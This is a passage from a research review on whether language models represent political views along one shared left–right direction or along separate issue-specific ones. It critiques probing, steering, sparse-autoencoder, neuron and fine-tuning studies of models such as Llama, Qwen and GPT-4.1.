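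Steering worked in all three models, but it worked best in Llama 2. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the text was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering strength therefore accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in slant in Llama 2 and about 15 per cent in the other two. When steering strength exceeded 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 per cent of the texts were coherent.

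The effects also differed by issue. All nine correlations were positive, but they were highest for immigration and abortion and lowest for free speech and trust in science. The researchers suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. The slant of the output can't show whether that is the whole explanation or whether the steering direction is also closer to the model's direction for some issues than for others, as the shared-plus-specific hypothesis predicts. Some steered texts didn't take a consistent position. In one text steered rightward, Llama 2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

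In Llama 2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in the later layers gave −0.022. Yet a head in layer 26 was among the ten best at predicting lawmakers' scores. Evidently, a good probe can detect political information in a layer where changing it has almost no effect on what the model writes. The result in later layers is also a partial control, since it shows that disturbing the heads does not by itself shift the politics of the text.

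None of the nine issues concerns taxes, welfare or foreign policy. The closest thing to an economic test is a smaller experiment on two events after Llama 2's training data ended, one of which was the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. Given a neutral summary of the strike, the model generated text that praised the workers' solidarity when steered left and called the strike unnecessary when steered right. Over 21 essays the correlation was 0.470, but with so few essays the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75.

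The other event was the ADVANCE Act, a law to promote nuclear power. The correlation was 0.479, even though the sample texts supported the law whether the researchers steered the model left or right. The leftward text emphasised the climate crisis and disadvantaged communities, and the rightward text emphasised independence from Russian and Chinese fuel. Steering changed the reasons the model gave for its position, and the rating of political slant reflected the change.

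DW-NOMINATE scores summarise votes on all subjects, so the probes may have blended several issue directions. Their effect on abortion texts is therefore weaker evidence that economic and social views share a direction than it would be if the scores measured only economics. In a talk about the work, Kim and colleagues did label the scale in economic terms, with economic equality and government intervention at the liberal end and deregulation and tax reduction at the conservative end.

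The same difficulty affects studies of outputs. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) prompted models with different political framings and found that their economic and social positions moved together. We would expect this from a linear left–right representation, but according to the paper, the pattern does not show what mechanism causes it.

### A partisan direction from tweets

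Tam avoided the reliance on names by training probes on the text of tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Each tweet was labeled with its author's party, so these probes could learn even less about differences within a party than those of Kim and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the first few layers contained little partisan information, but the AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and stayed above it. From that layer on, probes trained on different parts of the data had nearly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.9 or more.

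The probe's AUC at layer 18 was 0.945, or 0.935 when Tam tested it only on tweets it had not been trained on. Even the lower figure could overstate how well the probe detects politics if tweets by the same member appeared in both the training and test data, because the probe could then rely partly on that member's slogans, hashtags and home state.

Tam infers that the partisan representation has several dimensions because the difference of averages did much worse, with an AUC of 0.715. Unequal noise could also explain that gap, as the earlier two-entry example showed. A smaller gap would not have proved that there was only one dimension, either. When two groups differ in their averages but have the same pattern of noise, a single well-chosen direction always separates them as well as possible, however many features contribute to the difference.

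Tam obtained more relevant evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It used 64 of its 32,768 features for each tweet. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting party, five had a recognisable political theme and responded almost entirely to one party's tweets. One responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Others responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights, to Democratic tweets about abortion and guns, and to Republican tweets about crime and inflation.

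These features fit neither extreme hypothesis well. They are narrower than a general left–right axis, but several combine issues that a model with a direction for each issue would represent separately. The autoencoder may have created some of these combinations. Because it has only 64 features to describe each tweet, it can use a single feature for a frequent pairing, such as Republican talk of crime, even if the model represents party and subject separately. The themes are also Tam's own judgements, based on the 30 tweets that activated each feature most strongly.

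The steering experiment covered more of politics than the nine issues above, with 150 prompts on subjects including health care, taxes, affirmative action and international affairs. Tam reports systematic shifts but gives no success rates by subject, and the five political examples she prints are mixed. On a $15 minimum wage, the leftward completion described a study showing gains for 41 million workers, and the rightward one described a study showing a cost of $1,200 a year for the average family. On repealing Obamacare, both completions opposed repeal. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, the completions roughly reversed the parties' positions. The leftward one had Barack Obama calling it a grave threat to democracy, and the rightward one said that a law setting the number of justices at 13 would be constitutional.

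### What removing the direction left behind

When Tam removed the partisan direction at layer 18, some completions still leaned to one side. She offers three explanations. The model may have a general left-wing lean spread across its weights, which came from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and she removed only one. Or the partisan signal may reappear in later layers because the model stores it in more than one place.

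A general left-wing lean does not fit the examples well. The earlier completion about Medicare for All was conservative. Tam counts court-packing among the topics that still leaned left, but the completion she prints calls it "a disaster for American democracy", which was the usual Republican view. Several dimensions would explain leans in both directions, as would a signal that reappears in the layers after the removal. Running the probe again in those layers would help distinguish between these explanations.

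The removal may also have changed very little. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) measured 84 prompts along the same direction in the same model, and their readings ranged from −0.011 to 0.388. Removing the direction sets the reading to zero, so it would have moved any of these prompts by less than 0.4. The weaker steering setting in that study moved the reading by 6, about 36 times the 0.166 gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweets. The first paper scaled its steering differently, so the sizes may not match exactly. But the contrast suggests that steering can push activations far beyond anything ordinary political text produces, while removal changes them only slightly.

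The form of the prompt may matter more than the removal. In *The Neutral Mask*, the same model, given the words "Medicare for All would" with no intervention, began a new answer as a chatbot would and described the policy neutrally. In the earlier paper it had continued the sentence, so Tam probably used a different prompt format. The base version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions, also continued the sentence, and wrote that the policy would be a disaster for the American people. The conservative lean that survived the removal may just reflect the text that usually follows those words.

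Tam argues that this later training leaves the partisan direction in place but cuts its connection to the output. The five political features were active on some prompts in the base model but on none of the 84 prompts in the tuned model. Strengthening a single political feature made the base model's text partisan but left the tuned model's text balanced. The full direction did change the tuned model's output in the first paper, so training seems to weaken the connection rather than cut it completely. Both papers cover only Llama 3.1 8B.

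The 84 prompts also show that the direction responds to more than politics. The tuned model's answers were balanced, but their average reading was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet at 0.080. About a fifth of that reading came from a feature that responds to numbered lists, cited statistics and formal language, a style more common in the Republican tweets. Tam attributes most of the rest, 0.114, to the average position of all the congressional tweets. That can't be right as it stands, because that average must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080.

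The probes of Kim and colleagues had a similar problem. Their average readings on essays written without steering were slightly conservative for all three models (0.048 to 0.143 on a scale from −1 to 1), but GPT-4o rated the models' unsteered statements as liberal on average. The comparison is loose because the essays and statements came from different prompts. Still, a probe's zero point depends on its training texts, so an auditor could easily be wrong to treat a positive reading on another kind of text as proof of a conservative lean.

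## Do economic, foreign-policy, civil and social issues have directions of their own?

Hu and colleagues extracted directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions from eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used statements that each concerned one kind of issue, rather than politicians, whose views are mostly correlated across issues. They concluded that the directions become distinct in the later layers. Within each area, the directions can distinguish left from right very accurately. It is much less certain how separate they are from one another, because the main evidence is the angle between one pair of directions in one model.

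### Four scales from an online quiz

The four areas come from 8values, an online quiz that places people on four political scales. Hu and colleagues took the poles of each scale from the quiz and assigned 17 news topics to the scales.

| Area | Left pole | Right pole | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | economy and jobs, taxes, banking and finance |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation | world, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
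| Civil | liberty | authority | civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | technology, religion and faith, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

In their preprint, Hu and colleagues collected 970 headlines on these topics from AllSides, an American news site, and had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing statements on each one, about 10,000 in total. The prompt told GPT-4o to pretend to be an assistant with a given leaning who supported a particular idea, such as wealth redistribution or a flat tax. One headline reported that stocks were soaring while the public remained gloomy. The left-wing statement called for stronger government intervention to spread the benefits of growth, and the right-wing one blamed high taxes and recommended a flat tax. Because both sides discuss the same headlines, a probe cannot classify a statement's leaning from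 its subject alone.

The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each statement and extracted directions in three ways. The first was a linear probe. The second, which they call contrastive activation addition (CAA), takes the difference between the average activations of left-wing and right-wing statements. The third, representation engineering (RepE), takes the difference between the activations in each pair of opposing statements and finds the line along which these differences vary most.

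The table shows how accurately each method classified new GPT-4o statements, using the best layer in each model and averaging over the eight models.

| Area | Linear probe | CAA | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 96.8% | 88.7% | 65.9% |
| Diplomatic | 97.7% | 86.5% | 67.4% |
| Civil | 89.5% | 73.0% | 59.9% |
| Society | 94.2% | 79.1% | 60.0% |

Hu and colleagues attribute RepE's low scores to the fact that it does not use the labels. Part of the gap may come from how they classified the statements. The linear probes had an adjustable cut-off, but the other two methods had a cut-off fixed at zero. If right-wing statements had readings around 5 and left-wing ones around 7, a cut-off of 6 would separate them well, while a cut-off of zero would put them all on the same side and be right half the time. In Gemma-1B, RepE scored exactly 50 per cent on civil statements, as it would if this had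 happened. A low score in the last two columns therefore does not prove that the direction was poor.

### An angle with the wrong sign

Hu and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which they call correlation. In Llama3-8B, the RepE directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28.

Equality is a left-wing pole and authority a right-wing one, so their directions should have a negative cosine if the model organises issues by left and right. The cosine was 0.85, so moving the activations towards the left on economic issues also moved them towards the right on civil issues. Liberty is the opposite pole to authority, so if its direction is the reverse of authority's, equality and liberty have a cosine of −0.85. If noise were equal in every direction and a civil probe classified 90 per cent of civil statements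 correctly, an economic direction at that angle would classify only about 14 per cent correctly. Truth probes similarly ranked negated sentences the wrong way round.

Economic equality and civil authority both favour state power, though Hu and colleagues describe their similarity as a confusion between left and right. The ideas that GPT-4o had to support included "regulation" for both, while those for the opposite poles included deregulation for the market and autonomy for liberty. A direction that ran from less government to more would produce the high cosine at layer 8. In a plot of Llama3-8B's activations at layer 20, statements for the market also overlapped more with statements for liberty, so some of this pattern seems to persist well past layer 8. The pattern also resembles the contrast between protection and freedom that surveys found among voters in many countries.

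The high cosine could also come from the method. The line along which paired statements differ most may reflect their length or tone instead of their politics. Subtracting the average difference first, as many programs for principal component analysis do, would also remove the left–right difference common to all pairs. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues oriented theirs so that positive meant left, but if a component has little to do with politics, its orientation is nearly random, and the 0.85 could as easily have been −0.85. The linear probes improved markedly only from the fifth layer and became highly accurate in the middle layers, so the political signal at layer 8 may still have been weak.

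It is also somewhat unclear which directions the numbers describe. The text names economic equality and civil authority, but the published chart's caption lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition, none of which is an economic concept. Elsewhere the text calls tradition and authority left-leaning, although the framework defines both as right-leaning.

If the numbers describe equality and authority, the change across layers suggests that Llama3-8B represents statements by their wording or their attitude to government in earlier layers, and by something closer to their political side in later ones. Truth directions change similarly in Llama 3.1 8B, where a signal that reverses under negation fades by the middle layers. The change in Llama3-8B must come from the model's activations or from errors in the estimates, because Hu and colleagues applied the same method at every layer. They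 say instead that their method gradually disentangles the concepts in deeper layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Tam described each tweet's activation using 64 features and predicted the author's party from that description. At layer 18 the AUC was 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activation. By the last layer the gap had almost closed, which Tam takes to mean that partisanship becomes concentrated in fewer features. This trend is compatible with the previous one, though they may look like opposites, because a few late features could each combine a party with a particular group of issues.

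The −0.17 in layer 28 has the sign that a left–right axis would produce, so it does not show that economic and civil views are fully separate. It implies a cosine of 0.17 between equality and liberty. Under the shared-plus-specific structure described earlier, that corresponds to a common component of *a* = 0.41, which is weaker than in the worked case. The value could also be chance, because random cosines of about 0.1 in either direction are normal if the activations vary mainly along 100 directions.

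The text gives cosines for only one of the six pairs of issue areas. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model. Hu and colleagues found that steering worked best in the intermediate layers, so the angles in those layers are more likely to affect what the model writes.

### One probe for everything, or one for each area?

The researchers also trained a single-axis probe on left-wing and right-wing statements from all four areas. It did reasonably well on new GPT-4o statements. They then tested it and the four area probes on items based on two quizzes, 8values and AllSides' Rate Your Bias.

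Hu and colleagues made two comparisons in Llama3-8B. In the first, each area probe classified only the items from its own area, and the single-axis probe's score was its average over the four areas. In the second, every probe classified the whole set. They report that the single-axis probe became less accurate on the quiz items while the area probes stayed highly accurate, but they do not give the size of the difference in the text. They conclude that the area probes capture finer distinctions and generalise better.

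The whole-set comparison is the closest their study comes to testing cross-issue transfer, and a high score on it would be evidence against separate directions. In this model, the area probes averaged 96 per cent on new GPT-4o statements. Suppose an economic probe kept that accuracy on economic quiz items but scored at chance in the other three areas. With equal numbers of items in each area, it would get about 62 per cent of the whole set right, compared with about 85 per cent under the shared-plus-specific structure with *a* = 0.7 and 96 per cent with a single axis. If all four area probes were highly accurate on the whole set, each must have found a direction that works for the other areas too. The general statement that they stayed accurate does not distinguish between the two comparisons.

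The area-by-area comparison favours the area probes, because each one handles only items already sorted into its area. The single-axis probe uses one cut-off for all areas. Unless the activations are centred by area, that cut-off may suit some areas badly, even if the left–right direction is the same in every area.

Another explanation for the single-axis probe's decline supports the researchers' view. Any strong signal for government action would indicate opposite political sides on economic and civil questions, so a single probe could not use it. The probe would have to rely on weaker signals, which might not carry over to new wording.

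The quiz items also come from the same two organisations as the training data, so they are not fully independent of it. 8values supplied the concepts used in training, and AllSides supplied the headlines. One example from the economic test set mentions progressive wealth taxes and redistribution, both close to phrases in the list of ideas given to GPT-4o. The test shows that the probes can work on new formats and don't depend on particular headlines, but it does not test whether they would match a definition of left and right from another source.

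Hu and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompt mattered. The economic probe stayed accurate from the middle layers onwards with several prompts, although adding "The leaning is" after the statement helped most. A general political leaning is a natural way to complete that phrase, so adding it might make the directions for different areas more alike. Comparing the angles between the directions with and without the phrase would show how much they depend on the prompt.

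Their steering experiments used economic directions and economic questions. When they asked Mistral-7B about inheritance, leftward steering produced text questioning whether inherited wealth was legitimate, and rightward steering produced text describing inheritance as a fantastic way to pass on assets. With slightly stronger rightward steering, the output broke down into repeated phrases such as "fully support agree". In another test, rightward steering made "negative" a likely next word in the model's judgement of higher taxes on the rich, but "subject" replaced it in the last two layers, perhaps as the start of a statement that the question is subjective. These results are good evidence that the economic direction influences economic answers, but they don't show whether it would also change the model's answers on abortion or immigration.

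### Guns, race and shared vocabulary

In the preprint, Hu and colleagues state that their four areas do not overlap. They therefore assume that the corresponding activations don't overlap either, which is close to what the study needs to establish. Their result at layer 8 contradicts this assumption, and so do some of the statements. For example, one headline filed under society reported that Iowa had removed gender identity from its civil rights code. GPT-4o's left-wing response appealed to civil liberties and civil rights laws, which belong to the civil area. The shared vocabulary in statements like this could by itself make the progress and liberty directions more alike.

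Gun rights are an even worse fit for the civil scale. The American left generally favours gun control, but the scale puts liberty on the left and regulation on the right. GPT-4o therefore had to write about guns as a left-leaning assistant who supported liberty. It could follow American politics and call for regulation, which is right-wing on the scale, or follow the scale and defend gun ownership, in which case a conservative position was labelled left-wing.

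Free speech causes a similar problem. The scale puts censorship on the right, but Tam found complaints about censorship among the Republican themes in congressional tweets. Such mixed labels may help explain why the civil area had the lowest linear-probe accuracy in all eight models, from 85 per cent in Gemma-1B to 92 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The wide variety of civil topics could also contribute. Separate scores for guns, abortion and free speech would help test these explanations.

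Race has no area of its own, even though it produced the clearest second axis in Congress. It presumably enters through civil rights and voting rights, where a scale from liberty to authority is hard to apply because a federal law against discrimination gives one person more freedom by regulating another. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats race as a separate topic. It scored the answers of four open models on six topics and found that three of the models had nearly the same average position on race as on the economy. In Llama 3.1 8B both scores were −0.78, compared with −0.23 on crime. But similar average positions in a model's answers do not imply similar directions in its activations.

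Vocabulary is probably the most serious confound in the angles between the areas' directions. Pairing the statements controls for subject matter within an area, but the two sides still use different key terms, which vary by area. Economic statements contrast redistribution with a flat tax, while diplomatic ones contrast open borders with national sovereignty. The extracted directions will partly reflect those terms, which could lower the cosines between areas. Hu and colleagues do not report a word-frequency check.

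Models' answers also make a complete separation seem unlikely. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* describes a test with four personas that specified positions on economics and government power but did not mention social questions. Each model's position on social questions still varied by 32 to 62 percentage points across the personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on economics. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model to the traditional half of the social scale, and the other three left every model in the progressive half. The models included Qwen3.6 Max, so the pattern isn't limited to small open models. As with spillover from steering, though, models could produce the same result by inferring a persona's social views from its stated positions, without a shared direction.

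### Left, centre and right within one issue

Statements with only two labels can show that a model distinguishes left from right, but not that it represents the positions in between. Xia, Tang and Li (2026) examined this in *Ideology as a Problem*, using tweets that people had labelled as left, centre or right on twelve political topics. They plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 28 for two of the topics, globalization and the economy. In every case, the three groups lay roughly in order along the main direction, with the centrist tweets in a denser band between the other two.

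The models' answers reflected little of this order. When asked directly, Qwen-2.5-7B labelled almost every tweet as left, whatever its true label. Xia and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled tweets to train a small correction that uses the activations to adjust the probabilities of the three answers. It raised accuracy across all twelve facets from 45 to 66 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 47 to 67 per cent in Llama-3-8B. It helped even on topics where Llama-3-8B had done very badly, such as personal rights, where the F1 score (which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.07 to 0.37.

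These results, which come from tweets instead of statements written by GPT-4o, strengthen the case that a model can represent positions on an issue as a scale. They don't show whether globalization and the economy share a scale, because Xia and colleagues plotted each facet separately and did not report the angle between the two main directions. The separate plots would look orderly whether those directions were parallel or at right angles. The correction might have provided some evidence, but the description of the training doesn't make clear whether all twelve facets used the same direction. Even if they did, the training tweets covered every facet, so the correction could have combined several separate directions.

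### The missing transfer table

No published study appears to report how well political directions transfer between every pair of issues. The transfer tests by Zhang and by Kim and colleagues covered different tasks and kinds of source, not different issues. Tam suggests that removing the partisan direction may have had uneven effects because some topics lie closer to it than others, but did not measure a direction for each topic.

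*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) covers a different subject but shows how such a test could work. It studies how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its answer to another. The questions concerned activities, foods, animals and social groups. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activation after "No" from the activation after "Yes" to get a direction. He averaged the directions from three areas to estimate a shared direction, then used it to split each direction in the fourth area into a shared part and a remainder specific to the question. Because the fourth area was left out of the average, its own directions could not create the appearance of a shared one.

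The experiment covered 22 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a much wider range than the studies of political directions. The closer two questions' directions were, the more strongly an answer to one shifted the answer to the other the same way; the rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. Armstrong also removed a shared direction, this time estimated from all four areas, while the models answered questions about new examples. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, this left at most 15 per cent of the effect, while removing a random direction left at least 75 per cent.

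Researchers could apply the same procedure to economic, diplomatic, civil and social statements, averaging three of the directions and comparing the result with the fourth. Apart from estimation error, the cosine would be 1 if all four areas had the same direction and 0 if their directions were entirely separate. Under the shared-plus-specific structure with *a* = 0.7, it would be about 0.60. A negative cosine for the civil area would suggest that the model still represented support for government action instead of left and right. The transfer table would need only 16 scores for each layer, and Hu and colleagues have already published the code for training the four probes.

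## Does moving a model on one issue move it on the others?

Several teams have run a rougher version of the cross-issue transfer test on models' answers. They fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small set of left-wing or right-wing answers about one issue, then ask it about other issues. Its answers on those issues usually move the same way. A shared left–right direction would produce this spillover, but a model with separate directions could also produce it by learning to imitate a left-wing or right-wing character and predicting that character's other opinions.

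### Training on one topic

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics (crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science), with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each question. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about a single topic, then scored the models on all six topics from −1 (every answer left-wing) to 1 (every answer right-wing).

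Both models generally moved on the other topics too. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-wing on science after training on right-wing answers about race. Small amounts of data were often enough. A hundred left-wing answers about gender moved Llama 2 from roughly neutral on immigration to about −0.7, although a hundred right-wing answers had almost no effect on its immigration score.

Some topics overlap, so a question about equal pay could teach a model about both gender and the economy. Chen and colleagues therefore removed training questions that GPT-3.5 judged relevant to any of the other five topics. They also worried that the models might have picked up only a partisan tone, which GPT-4, who graded the answers, would recognise on any subject. To check, they gave the models the Political Compass test, whose 62 questions place people on an economic axis and a social one. Whatever the training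 topic, left-wing training moved the models towards the libertarian left, and right-wing training moved them towards the authoritarian right.

The wording of the main test is harder to defend because the prompt asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". This requires the model to take a side, and training on any one topic could determine which side it takes on the others.

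Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on economic issues also shifted its answers on other issues. They trained the model on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers from a left-wing, right-wing or balanced point of view. Another model then judged its answers to questions in ten other areas, including criminal justice and the environment. Many of these questions simply asked for an opinion. On average, left-wing training moved the answers 0.17 points to the left, and right-wing training moved them 0.19 points to the right. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge showed the same pattern.

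The effect was weaker in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, at 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. It also weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training data. The left-wing version of GPT-4.1 then kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten areas, while the right-wing version differed in only two.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model infers a character. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music, answered either by a conservative, working-class fan of country music or by a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. The answers were about songs and artists, but the model's politics moved in the expected directions. A version trained to sound like a snobbish classical-music professor gave hostile answers about transgender people but moved left on the environment. If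 training had pushed the model along a single axis, its answers on both issues should have moved the same way.

Prompting partly tests this explanation, because a few examples in the prompt might be enough if the model only had to recognise a character. Five examples reproduced most of the shift on economic questions, but much less of the right-wing version's shift on other questions. Fine-tuning therefore did more than the five examples, but it also gave the model far more evidence of the character, through repeated training on 200 examples.

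The right-wing version also gave more extreme answers to prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. Its score on these prompts rose from 0.11 to 0.31, not far below the left-wing version's 0.37. The score measures how extreme an answer is, so some of the rise could come from right-wing replies to left-wing prompts. Training may also have made the model less reluctant to say extreme things in general, which would be a side effect rather than a move along a political axis.

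### Favourite sports teams

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject does not always shift its politics consistently. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B to name a favourite team, one on 99 examples with teams from the American South and the other on 98 with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern version would become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal, then asked both nine political questions with answers on a scale from 0 to 9.

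Both versions moved away from the original model in similar ways, with no clear lean to the left or right. They expressed more support for the constitutional right to bear arms, a conservative position in the United States, and for abortion, a liberal one. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model almost always rated it at 9.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original usually denied having, or that they may have become less coherent. When asked to explain an answer of 9 on abortion, the coastal version once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training data may have contributed to this incoherence, because every example asked the same question and nearly a hundred different answers were correct. The models could have learned to spread their probability over many answers.

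The result provides little evidence about whether issues share a direction, because the training examples contained no position on any issue. It is more useful as a control, because if fine-tuning by itself pushed models left or right on everything, these two should have moved that way too. The contrast with the music experiment also makes sense if models infer characters, since one can infer much less about a person from a team's name than from a paragraph about why they love country music. But the two experiments used different models and different amounts of text, so the comparison is rough.

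### General and topic-specific neurons

Looking inside the models could show whether training on different topics changes the same components. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* describes a search for such shared components in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The researchers used Chen and colleagues' data to train twelve versions of each model, a left-wing and a right-wing one for each of the six topics.

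They then compared neurons, the individual units in each layer's small network. A neuron's activation is a single number at each token. For each topic, the researchers ran the same text through the left-wing and right-wing versions and scored every neuron by the difference:

score = √[average of (*r* − *l*)²]

Here *r* and *l* are the neuron's activations in the right-wing and left-wing versions, and the average is over all tokens in the models' responses. The researchers selected the top 5 per cent of neurons for each topic. They called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons, and the rest of each topic's selection topic-specific neurons.

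General neurons made up about 4.35 per cent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 per cent. These figures add up to the 5 per cent cut-off, so the 0.65 per cent seems to be the share for a single topic. About 87 per cent of each topic's list was therefore common to all six topics. If the lists had been unrelated, fewer than two neurons in 100 million would have appeared on all of them.

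The researchers used activation patching to test what the neurons do. While an original model wrote its answers, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a right-wing version. The original models mostly leaned left. Patching the general neurons moved their answers to the right on all six topics. Patching one topic's specific neurons mainly moved the answers on that topic.

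The researchers also repeated the training on right-wing answers with the general neurons frozen, so their output weights could not change. The table shows the spillover, measured as the typical (root-mean-square) change in a model's position on the five topics it was not trained on. Positions run from −1 to 1. The averages over the six training topics come from the published results for each topic.

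| Model | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |

The paper reports a reduction of about 20 per cent, which seems to refer to the absolute fall of about 0.20 in three of the four models. Spillover was at least a third lower than with ordinary training, while the models still moved about as far on the topic they were trained on. Most of the spillover remained, so other parts of the models must also have contributed to it.

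### What the neuron categories leave open

The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. A neuron on five of the six lists counts as topic-specific, even though it responds to nearly every topic. The lists also depend on the cut-off, so a neuron that just misses the top 5 per cent on one topic does not count as general. Counting how many neurons appear on one list, two lists and so on would show whether the topic-specific neurons each belong to a single topic.

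A neuron on all six lists might not represent the same left–right distinction on each topic, because the score squares the differences and so discards their signs. Suppose a model has only two neurons. On the economy, moving from left to right raises both by the same amount, but on crime it raises the first and lowers the second by that amount. The two political directions are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, yet both neurons would appear on both lists and count as general. Two topics can therefore involve the same neurons without sharing a direction. Averaging the signed differences for each topic and comparing the averages by cosine similarity would test whether the topics share one.

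Patching could also help answer this if, for example, activations from the version trained on race changed the answers about taxes. But in the paper, the activations for each question seem to come from the version trained on that question's topic. If so, the shift on all six topics shows that the general neurons matter for every topic, but not that they carry the same signal for each one.

The scoring method may also favour neurons whose activations are large. If one neuron's activations typically range from −10 to 10 and another's from −0.1 to 0.1, the same proportional change will give the first a score 100 times as high. Neurons like the first could appear on all six lists whatever the training was about. Most of the selected neurons were in the last layers, where small changes from all the earlier layers can accumulate.

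Style is another possible explanation. GPT-4 wrote all the training answers, and its left-wing and right-wing answers may differ in similar ways across topics. In one example, about whether the criminal justice system treats black people fairly, the left-wing answer is that systemic biases are to blame, and the right-wing answer is that each case should be judged individually. A neuron that responds to talk of systems or of individuals would be useful on most of the six topics. The dataset files this example under crime although it is also about race, so training on crime may partly be training on race.

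Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left spillover almost unchanged in three models and slightly increased it in Llama 3.1 8B, so the reduction does not come merely from training fewer neurons. But most random neurons probably change little during fine-tuning, so freezing them would make little difference anyway. A stricter comparison would freeze neurons that change just as much when a model learns something non-political, such as a formal or casual tone. The paper also reports no random comparison for patching. Copying several per cent of all neurons from a right-wing model might move the answers to the right whichever neurons the researchers chose.

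Another result complicates the idea that the general neurons cause the spillover. The researchers repeated the freezing experiment with cut-offs from 2.5 to 25 per cent. Raising the cut-off adds neurons to the general group without removing any, so if these neurons cause the spillover, it should fall further or level off. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on crime, spillover fell from 0.85 without freezing to 0.43 at the 5 per cent cut-off, but was 0.70 at 25 per cent. The researchers say that their method separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely at high cut-offs. That could explain the rise if the larger group included neurons the model needed to learn about crime alone, so that training had to use components that affect every topic.

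The freezing experiment is the study's best evidence that the topics share something. It fits the shared-plus-specific structure, because limiting changes to some neurons reduced spillover without undoing what the model learned about the training topic. The topics could still share a style or a character rather than an ideological direction.

### Steering and its side effects

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so researchers can control its effect more precisely than that of fine-tuning. Kozlowski and Boutyline used their 32 semantic scales to study the side effects of steering in two Llama and two Qwen models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They made a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. They then added the "beautiful" direction to the activations for a word such as "piano" and measured whether the model became more likely to call it soft.

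The researchers did this for 360 words and every pairing of the scales, and spillover grew with the cosine between the two directions. They altered activations only at the word, not where the model produced its answer. The effect therefore had to pass through the model's own processing and could not have come from directly raising the probability of "soft".

Spillover was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but so was the effect on the scale the researchers meant to change. They conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, not that its scales are more independent. Spillover in a large model therefore has to be compared with the intended effect.

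None of the 32 scales is a political issue, although a few, such as equal–unequal, come close. Kim and colleagues tested steering on nine political issues, but they derived their directions from overall voting scores instead of positions on single issues, so their results cannot show whether the pattern holds for politics.

The link between cosine and spillover could come from inference in later layers instead of direct overlap. In the same study, the cosines closely followed the associations between scales in a survey of 1,750 people, so a model that inferred softness from beauty would show the same pattern.

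### One direction, three tasks

Zhang's 2025 paper applied political steering to three domestic issues (abortion, the border wall and transgender people's access to bathrooms) and three foreign ones (military aid to Ukraine, military aid to Israel and humanitarian aid to Gaza). It used Kim and colleagues' method to find directions that predict lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements on these issues in the style of 40 members of Congress.

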